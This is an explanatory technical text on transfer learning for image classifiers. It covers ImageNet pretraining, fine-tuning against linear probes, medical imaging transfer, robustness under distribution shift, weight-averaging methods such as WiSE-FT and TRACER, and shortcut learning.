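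The figure of 0.99 also depends on training all the networks in the same way. When the networks were used as their developers had published them, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right class. These techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they made the fixed features worse by about as much as the gap between the best and the worst of the 16 networks. They mattered much less after fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy alone is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a network to use with a linear probe.

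Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but on two datasets the gain was tiny. The best network scored 92.7% on Stanford Cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when fine-tuned. On a dataset of aircraft, it scored 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only ten broad classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. A network can therefore label ImageNet's cars correctly without learning to tell one model year from the next.

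Pretraining still saved time on these datasets. Averaged over all 12, a fine-tuned network came close to its best accuracy after 26 passes through the training data, while a network trained from scratch needed 444. This is a 17-fold speedup in training steps.

The gain in accuracy also shrank as target data grew. With fewer than about 800 pictures in total, a linear probe matched or beat fine-tuning. On the aircraft pictures, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at 16 pictures per class.

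### Medical scans and the scale of the weights

A chest X-ray has no central object like a dog or a teapot, and a doctor looks for small local changes in texture. Developers of medical models still routinely started from networks trained on ImageNet. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared this with training from scratch, using about 250,000 photographs of the retina. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

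Pretraining raised the AUC of a ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7%. A simpler network, with about a twentieth of the parameters, scored 95.8% with or without pretraining, although it was far worse than ResNet-50 at classifying ImageNet pictures. On chest X-rays, pretraining made all five networks better at recognizing edema, by 0.6 to 4.9 points, but made four of the five worse at recognizing consolidation, another lung condition.

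*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) attributes these small gains to the mismatch between natural and medical images. The mismatch probably matters, but so does the amount of target data. With only 5,000 retina photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC by 2.4 points. Smaller networks gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points with that much data, and Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the data. That is true, but the pretrained ResNet-50 was the best network they tested on 5,000 photographs, so a developer with few scans had a good reason to use it.

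They then asked how much of the benefit came from features at all. In a deep network, every layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, and poorly scaled weights can make signals grow or fade from layer to layer, which slows learning. Pretrained weights already have a workable scale. To isolate this effect, Raghu and colleagues calculated the mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same two values:

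$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu,\,\tilde\sigma^2)$$

The new weights have the old scale but none of the old features.

| Retina photographs used for training | From scratch, AUC (%) | Only the scale of the pretrained weights (%) | Full pretrained weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not reported | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

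With 10,000 photographs, scale alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. It also made training much faster. The differences in the last two rows are too small to interpret.

The network did reuse some features, mostly in its lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues copied different numbers of pretrained layers and found that the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. Replacing that layer with edge and stripe detectors generated from a formula worked just as well. The rest of the pretrained network was mostly unnecessary. A network with pretrained weights in its lower part and random weights in an upper part of half the usual width matched full pretraining in both accuracy and training speed.

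### Scrambled pictures

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, separated the benefit of pretrained features from pretraining's other benefits by changing the target pictures rather than the weights. They cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling large blocks leaves a shape such as a dog's ear mostly intact, but shuffling single pixels destroys every shape and texture and preserves only the pixel values. If pretraining helps only through its features, the help should disappear as the blocks shrink.

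For real photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as feature reuse predicts. This did not happen for quick doodles, which look so unlike photographs that the network may have had few features to reuse. Pretrained networks also learned scrambled pictures almost as fast as intact ones, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically, so the speedup from pretraining doesn't depend on recognizable features.

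Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to "low-level statistics", meaning properties of the pixel values that survive shuffling. Raghu and colleagues' experiment suggests a more specific cause, the scale of the weights, since well-scaled weights would help with scrambled pictures too. But neither experiment shows that scale accounts for all of the remaining benefit.

Pretraining also affects which solution a network ends up with. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained network separately, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. All of them worked about as well as the two fine-tuned networks. Two networks trained from scratch were much further apart, and the networks between them failed, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pair also shared more mistakes than the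 pair trained from scratch. A pretrained network thus seems to stay in one region of good solutions, called a basin, during fine-tuning.

### Training from scratch for longer

If pretraining mostly saves time, a network trained from scratch should catch up when trained for longer. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested this on COCO, a dataset for object detection, where a model must find each object and draw a box around it. After a typical fine-tuning schedule, the pretrained network had an average precision of 40.3 and the one trained from scratch had 36.8. With three times as much training, the pretrained network reached 41.1 and the one trained from scratch reached 41.3.

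The threefold difference in training leaves out pretraining, which typically means going through all of ImageNet's training pictures a hundred times. Even with its longer schedule, the network trained from scratch saw far fewer pictures in total than the pretrained one.

Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO training images. They chose the training settings that suited the pretrained network and used the same settings for the one trained from scratch.

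| COCO training pictures | Pretrained, average precision | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch stops working well somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 pictures. With 1,000 pictures, the network trained from scratch still fit its training data, so its poor score came from overfitting and more training would not have helped. Tuning the settings for training from scratch raised the score only to 5.4.

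Training from scratch also fell behind on PASCAL VOC, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with ImageNet pre-training, although VOC has 15,000 training pictures. Each picture contains about 2.3 objects, compared with about seven in COCO. VOC therefore has about 35,000 training objects, which is between the COCO subset where training from scratch failed (about 25,000) and the one where it kept up (about 70,000). VOC also has fewer categories, so this comparison is rough.

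Yosinski and colleagues did find a lasting gain with 645,000 target pictures, but both of their tasks consisted of naming ImageNet objects. Detection also requires locating objects precisely, which ImageNet's labels don't teach. Consistent with this, the networks trained from scratch compared most favorably with the pretrained ones when He and colleagues counted only tightly fitting boxes.

### What theory says about shared features

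The earlier bounds on target error assume one task and two distributions. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) considers many tasks, where the correct answer for task $j$ is $f_j(h(x))$, apart from noise. All the tasks share the feature map $h$, which turns a picture $x$ into a short list of numbers, and only the final step $f_j$ differs. A linear probe has this structure, with a pretrained network as $h$ and the new last layer as $f_j$.

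The learner first estimates $h$ from $t$ pretraining tasks with $n$ examples each. It then freezes the features and learns only the final step of a new task from $m$ examples. Let $C(\mathcal{H})$ measure the complexity of the set of possible feature maps, and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of the possible final steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above the best possible on the new task is at most

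$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

The first term is the error from imperfect features, and it shrinks as the total amount of pretraining data, $nt$, grows. An earlier general bound, published by Andreas Maurer and colleagues in 2016, shrank only with the number of tasks, so more pictures per task could not improve it. The second term is the error from learning the final step. It doesn't contain $C(\mathcal{H})$, and this is where the savings come from. A learner that ignores the pretraining tasks has an error of about

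$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

Suppose the features have a complexity of 1,000,000 and the final step has a complexity of 100 (both values are invented). Learning the task from scratch then takes about 10,000 times as many examples of the task as starting with good features, for the same error.

The number $\nu$ measures task diversity. The learner never sees the correct features directly and can only judge them by how well they serve the pretraining tasks. Take any wrong feature map $h'$. Let $\bar{d}(h')$ be the extra error it causes on average across the pretraining tasks, even with the best final steps, and let $d(h')$ be the extra error it causes on the worst new task of interest. The pretraining tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if every $h'$ satisfies

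$$d(h') \le \frac{\bar{d}(h')}{\nu}+\epsilon$$

With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, features that cost 1 point of error in pretraining can cost up to 10 on a new task. (The full bound also adds $\epsilon$ to the error.)

For linear final steps, $\nu$ is small when the pretraining tasks rarely use some feature. Suppose the two features are an object's shape and its surface texture. If half of the tasks depend only on shape and half only on texture, the learner gets plenty of information about both. If 99 tasks in 100 depend only on shape, $\nu$ is about 50 times smaller, so the first error term is 50 times larger. If no task depends on texture, $\nu$ is 0 and there is no guarantee for a new task that does.

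This fits the results on Stanford Cars, since ImageNet's ten car classes hardly require the features that distinguish one make from another. It may also explain why Huh and colleagues could remove many classes with little loss in performance on other tasks, if the remaining classes still required most of the same features.

However, the theory's assumptions exclude many of the cases people care about. All tasks must draw their inputs from the same distribution, which rules out pretraining on photographs and moving to X-rays. The correct features must be among those the network can compute. The theory also assumes that the features stay frozen, and Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work. As with the bounds based on VC dimension, a large network's complexity is too high for the formula to give a useful number.

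### Pictures that did not come from the web

Kornblith and colleagues' 12 datasets cover very different subjects, but Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much like ImageNet. People had taken the pictures for other reasons, and researchers later turned them into classification tasks.

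Fang and colleagues therefore chose six datasets whose makers had collected the pictures to classify them. They fine-tuned 19 network designs on each, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and tuned the training settings extensively. Across all 19 designs, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on these datasets. Much of that trend came from the weakest networks, so the team also fitted lines only to networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. The slopes below use each task's own performance measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

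| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detecting skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnosing diseased plants | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grading eye disease in retina photographs | 0.01 | 0.06 |
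| EuroSAT | Classifying land use in satellite pictures | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A slope of 0.05 means that ten more points on ImageNet are associated with half a point more on the new task. On four of the six tasks, about a decade of better designs after VGG, a network from 2014, improved results little or not at all. The two larger slopes are uncertain because the points scatter widely around their lines.

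A flat line could also mean that the task is already solved, with no room for improvement. That is probably the case for EuroSAT, where most networks scored above 99%. To check the others, Fang and colleagues compared their results on four datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts public competitions, with those of the winners. On the eye disease task, where 1 is a perfect score, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with larger pictures, more training data and more varied alterations of the training pictures. ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with the same changes. The winning team scored 0.936, and one of its networks alone scored 0.927. Much higher scores were therefore possible, but designs that do better on ImageNet did not produce them.

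The cassava competition shows the same pattern. Its winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% for MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer, while a combination of networks reached 91.3%. The evidence from melanoma is weaker because the result depends on the measure. Fang and colleagues scored the networks by how well they ranked the cases, but ordering the networks by accuracy matched their ImageNet order more closely.

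Fang and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations for the difference from Kornblith and colleagues' results. The training sets were similar in size, and the number of parameters didn't predict success. The new tasks had only two to 28 classes, but this can't explain the difference, because Fang and colleagues found the strong correlation again on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with their own training procedure. The cutoff at 70% can't explain it either, since all of Kornblith and colleagues' networks were above it.

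That leaves the source of the pictures as a plausible cause. By a standard measure of distance between sets of pictures, the six datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets were. This explanation also fits the stable order of designs on ImageNot, whose pictures came from the web. But among the six, a dataset's distance from ImageNet doesn't predict its slope. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet and have the steepest slope, while photographs of cassava leaves look fairly similar to ImageNet and have an almost flat one. With only six datasets, "not from the web" may be a proxy for several other differences, such as reliance on fine texture or unusual viewpoints.

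The slopes show that a developer who wants to grade retina photographs gains little by choosing the network with the highest ImageNet score. Pretraining itself may still have helped with these tasks, since the slopes only compare pretrained networks with each other. The six tasks did have something in common, because for all of them except EuroSAT, a network's average performance on the other five helped predict its result better than ImageNet accuracy alone could.

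### Pretraining on other pictures

Many developers still start from ImageNet. Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, took a vision transformer pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on 16,581 pictures to sort vehicles into six body types. Their system was right 94% of the time on a street that had also supplied some of the training pictures, and 89% of the time at other locations. They didn't train a network from scratch, so we don't know how much ImageNet helped. Most of their pictures came from Stanford Cars, where pretraining had added little. But they had fewer than 100 pictures each of large vans and commercial trucks, and pretraining is most useful when examples are that scarce.

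Larger web collections help with some tasks on which ImageNet progress had stalled. When Fang and colleagues kept the network design fixed and replaced ImageNet pretraining with CLIP's, results improved for camera traps, proteins and cassava, but not clearly for the other three tasks. They suspect that a large enough model trained on enough of the web can do well on almost any web-scraped test, because those tests come from the distribution it has learned. Retina photographs and satellite pictures are rare on the web, so training on more web images may not help much with those tasks.

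Since then, pretraining has come to depend less on labels, which makes it practical to pretrain on pictures from the field where a model will be used. RETFound, released in 2023, started from ImageNet weights, continued training on 1.6 million unlabeled retinal images, and then diagnosed eye diseases better than networks pretrained on ImageNet alone. But specialist pictures aren't always the better choice, even for a specialist task. In August 2025, Meta released DINOv3, with one version trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled web pictures and another on 493 million satellite pictures. The satellite version was better at estimating the height of trees, while the web version was better at recognizing what a satellite picture shows.

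DINOv3 also has mixed results on medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that the version trained on web images beat some models built for medicine on several tasks, although its training had not focused on medical images. Its features worked poorly for microscope slides of tissue, electron microscopy and PET scans. Larger versions were not reliably better than smaller ones.

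## What does fine-tuning do to a model's accuracy under distribution shift?

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's training images makes it much more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on most of the shifted test sets. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured both effects on a large version of CLIP (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021).

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Only the output layer trained (%) | Whole network fine-tuned (%) |
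|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning also reduced CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, from 5.7 points to 1.3, even though its accuracy there rose by 6 points. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 64.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for an ordinary model that matches CLIP's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning, and 75.5% for one that matches its accuracy afterwards, a rise of 10.7 points.

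### Robustness peaks partway through fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked this loss during fine-tuning. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and took networks pretrained on Google's 300 million pictures and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They tested each network after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked and then shrank. By the end, none was left on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

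Accuracy on the shifted pictures kept rising while effective robustness disappeared, so these networks were moving back to the line of ordinary models. Their predictions also became more like those of ordinary models. Mania and Sra had explained the line by arguing that better models mostly get the same pictures right as worse ones. When its effective robustness peaked, a pretrained network broke this rule much more often than ordinary models do. Of the ImageNet pictures that no ordinary model classified correctly, one such network got 10% right. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 of these pictures and saw no pattern in them.

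They also tried to preserve the robustness during fine-tuning, but failed. One idea was that the network might lose it by forgetting its pretraining. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 was no better, so a network can apparently stay accurate on its old task and still lose its robustness on the new one.

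Another attempt kept the pretrained output layer by labelling the CIFAR-10 pictures with matching ImageNet classes, but this made no significant difference either. Training on only the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. No tested schedule of easy and hard pictures achieved both high effective robustness and high final accuracy.

### How a new output layer can distort good features

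When developers add an output layer for a new task, they usually start it from random numbers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this damages the features underneath. They prove it for a simplified network with two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix $B$, turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$. The output layer $v$ combines the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. If the correct answer is $y$, the squared error has the gradients

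$$\nabla_v = 2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,Bx, \qquad \nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top$$

Each training step moves $v$ and $B$ a little way against these gradients, with three consequences.

1. The random output layer makes large errors at first. The error $v^\top Bx-y$ appears in both gradients, so training changes the features as well as the output layer.
2. The features change only in directions that the fine-tuning data cover. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^\top u = 0$, and $Bu$ stays exactly as it was.
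3. The output layer adapts to the changed features. On inputs that extend in the direction $u$, part of the features is still the old one, and the new output layer no longer fits it.

A small example with invented numbers shows the damage. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already produced a single feature equal to $x_1+x_2$, so the ideal output weight is 1. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0.

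A linear probe leaves the feature alone and finds the weight of 1, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from a random weight, say $v=2$, so its first predictions are twice too large. It can correct them by lowering $v$ or by lowering $b$, the coefficient of $x_1$ in the feature, and it does some of each. With very small steps, $v^2-b^2$ never changes, so it stays at $2^2-1^2=3$. Training stops when $vb=1$, at $v=1.82$ and $b=0.55$. The network now computes

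$$x_1 + 1.82\,x_2$$

The fine-tuned model makes no error on the fine-tuning distribution, but its output is 82% too high on an input with $x_1=0$. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because $v$ only falls from 2 to 1.82 during fine-tuning and never comes near 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pretrained features are perfect and the fine-tuning data don't cover every direction, then apart from special cases, a linear probe has no out-of-distribution error, while full fine-tuning has some error there throughout training. If the features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error because it can correct the features where it has data.

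The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. The output layer then starts close to where it should end, so the errors are small and the features barely move. In the example, $v$ would start at 1 and nothing would change. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works covers only the case of perfect features, for which the probe alone would have been enough.

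### Probing first, on real networks

They then compared the three methods on real networks, with six fine-tuning datasets and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The 7-point OOD gap between the first two rows falls to 5 points without DomainNet. On that dataset, the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The probe was 24 points more accurate than fine-tuning on those test images, and it was also more accurate on sketches.

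The exceptions are consistent with the theory. Full fine-tuning beat the probe on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% against 82.7%) and ImageNetV2, the two test sets made to copy the originals, and on a test with new kinds of animals when the team used a weaker pretrained network. But full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe, even when the team used the OOD labels to pick the best stopping point, which no developer could do in practice.

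*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on DomainNet. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on the other styles. Linear probing averaged 26.6% accuracy and full fine-tuning 34.5%. The theory assumes good pretrained features, and these were probably not good enough for this shift because ImageNet contains few drawings. Probing first and then fine-tuning again did best, at 36.8%.

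The direct evidence for distortion is mixed. In the linear model, features outside the training data's directions do not change. In a real network, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD pictures nearly as far as those of ID pictures (an average distance of 0.0167 versus 0.0188). Stronger evidence is that both distances fell to about 0.001 when they trained a probe before fine-tuning.

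But a random output layer can't be the whole cause. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, which is already a good output layer, and accuracy on the shifted sets still fell by almost 5 points. Andreassen and colleagues' networks also lost their effective robustness with the old output layer in place.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy comes after training. Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all the weights in the pretrained network and $\theta_1$ the same list after fine-tuning. They average the two lists, number by number:

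$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the pretrained network) to 1 (the fine-tuned network). The result is a single network, so it takes no extra compute to run, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training. This method is called WiSE-FT.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% on the five shifted sets. Its average on the shifted sets was 8 points higher than the fine-tuned network's and 3.5 points higher than the pretrained network's, and it beat both on all six test sets. Choosing $\alpha$ using the shifted test sets would have added only half a point, so a developer with no labeled target data can reasonably use 0.5. Averaging the weights improved on the fine-tuned network by 6.2 points on wildlife pictures from new cameras and 3.5 points on satellite pictures from other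 times and places. It also raised accuracy on Stanford Cars, where there was no shift, from 91.6% to 93.3%.

Averaging the two networks doesn't always recover all the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), plain fine-tuning lowered a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6%, and averaging raised it to 75.1%. On ImageNet-A, averaging also recovered most of the loss but not all of it.

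Still, averaging makes fine-tuning less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who compared only ImageNet accuracy would have missed the larger difference. After averaging, even the model trained with the riskier learning rate did well on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

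### Why averaging can work at all

If only the output layer has changed, the reason is simple. Both networks compute the same features $g(x)$, and the class scores are linear in the output weights $W$, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores:

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1$$

Averaged scores favor whichever model is more confident. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the pretrained model scores "dog" 3 points above "wolf" and the fine-tuned model scores "wolf" 1 point above "dog" (invented values). With $\alpha=0.5$, "dog" wins by one point. Averaging helps if the more confident model on each kind of data is also the more accurate one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP was more confident than its fine-tuned version under distribution shift and less confident on ImageNet. The two models also made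 fairly different mistakes, so averaging could correct some of them.

None of this explains why averaging all the layers works, because a deep network's output is not linear in its weights. A likely reason is that the straight line from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights stays inside one basin of good solutions, like the line Neyshabur and colleagues tested between two fine-tuned copies of a network. Accuracy at every point on the line from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights was at least as high as a weighted average of the accuracies at its ends. It is still an open question why the middle of this line is so good for shifted pictures in particular.

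*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) suggests that averaging helps because the two networks rely on different spurious features, such as a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Averaging weakens the influence of each feature, so a single misleading one is less likely to decide the answer. The paper also warns that fine-tuned models are overconfident on shifted data, so some of their wrong answers remain after averaging. This is compatible with the confidence measurements above, since a model can be less confident than CLIP on average and still too confident when it is wrong.

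Tuning can leave a model's confidence poorly matched to its accuracy even when the network is frozen. Prompt tuning, for example, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts only the text that accompanies each class name. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) found that prompt tuning made CLIP underconfident on the classes in the tuning data and overconfident on new ones.

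### Small datasets and very large pretraining sets

ImageNet is unusually large for a fine-tuning dataset. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on one of eight smaller datasets, such as ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet, and tested them on the other seven. A network pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points on average. A network of the same design, pretrained on two billion captioned pictures from LAION and then on ImageNet, lost 38.1 points. It had started far ahead of the first network but ended up less accurate. Smaller CLIP models without the ImageNet step lost 7 points when pretrained on 100 million pictures, 24 with 400 million and 33 with two billion.

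These losses are too large to be typical. After the model pretrained on two billion pictures was fine-tuned on the 196 classes of Stanford Cars, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.6% to 6.8%. The training settings caused much of the damage. With a different optimizer and a much lower learning rate, the loss of 38.1 points shrank to 4.8. The two networks with the largest pretraining sets were still the least robust of their design, which seems to conflict with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data makes fine-tuned networks more robust. The amount of fine-tuning data may explain the difference, since Hwang and colleagues found much larger losses when they fine-tuned on small subsets of ImageNet than on large ones. A developer with few pictures and a very large pretrained model has good reason to train only the output layer, which lowered the network's accuracy by just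 2 points here.

### Robust fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods hold the network close to its pretrained state during training instead of repairing it afterwards. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, analyze a common way of doing this, self-distillation, in which a penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages the network from giving different outputs than a "teacher", here the pretrained network. They again use a linear model, but with a fixed output layer. Let $W_0$ be the pretrained weights, $P$ the projection onto the directions the fine-tuning data cover, and $W^\star$ the best solution for the new task within those directions. Plain fine-tuning leads to

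$$W_{\text{plain}} = W_0(I-P) + W^\star$$

It leaves everything outside the data's directions alone and discards everything that pretraining had learned inside them. That may be how a model loses robustness without a random output layer. Self-distillation keeps part of the old knowledge:

$$W_{\text{distilled}} = W_0(I-P) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0P + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W^\star$$

In this linear model, the result is identical to averaging the pretrained and plainly fine-tuned weights with $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. In real networks, which are not linear, the choice of teacher matters. A fixed pretrained teacher always keeps the student from reaching the best solution for the new task. A teacher that tracks the student's recent weights becomes almost identical to the student and stops having any effect. TRACER's teacher averages the student's weights over all of training, counting those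 from the beginning and end more heavily.

The table gives Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' results for a mid-sized CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's original caption-matching loss, Model Stock averages weights, and CaRot combines caption matching with a teacher model that tracks the student. The last column compares each ImageNetV2 score with the score predicted by Recht and colleagues' formula.

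| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | ImageNetV2, points above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 6.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 | 0.8 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 82.1 | 59.4 | 1.1 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 60.6 | 1.1 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 62.4 | 1.7 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 | 2.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 | 2.5 |

The better fine-tuning methods improve absolute accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. TRACER, for example, is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP by 14 points on ImageNet and 6 points on the shifted sets. But these methods still trade away effective robustness, as Andreassen and colleagues described. Even TRACER keeps less than half of zero-shot CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2.

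Plain fine-tuning still does as much harm as it did in 2021. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it also severely reduces CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on other tasks. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the familiar pattern in which longer training keeps improving the fit to ImageNet while performance on shifted images declines. Its method reaches 83.3% on ImageNet and beats the best earlier out-of-distribution result by 0.9 points. Most of this research still uses the CLIP models of 2021, so it provides little evidence about the largest models of 2026. Hwang and colleagues did include SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like model from 2025, which lost 26 points under their harsh settings.

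Fine-tuning does not always involve this trade-off. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, on one set of questions and tested it on nine others. Its accuracy on the others did not fall, and averaging its weights with the pretrained ones made the model less accurate. Fine-tuning may have taught PaliGemma a way of answering that works on all ten sets, whereas CLIP could already name the objects in ImageNet and so had more accuracy to lose.

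Weight averaging also helps language models, where fine-tuning on worked solutions tends to make answers more accurate but less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of early and later versions of a model to combine the variety of the early ones with the accuracy of the later ones. Further training by trial and error reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model.

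## When does higher accuracy on the training distribution go with lower accuracy elsewhere?

Fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet and less accurate on sketches, partly because the network lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. A network trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge to lose, but it can have a similar trade-off when something in the training pictures helps it identify the class there but causes errors elsewhere.

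### Shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere. A network that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them and another that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image. When a simple cue and a complex one both fit the training labels, networks tend to learn the simple one. A test set drawn from the same source contains the same link, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem.

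Texture is a common simple cue. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two classes, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. In nearly all photographs, wrinkled gray skin is evidence of an elephant, but this cue isn't useful in a line drawing. That is consistent with the large losses of ImageNet models on sketches.

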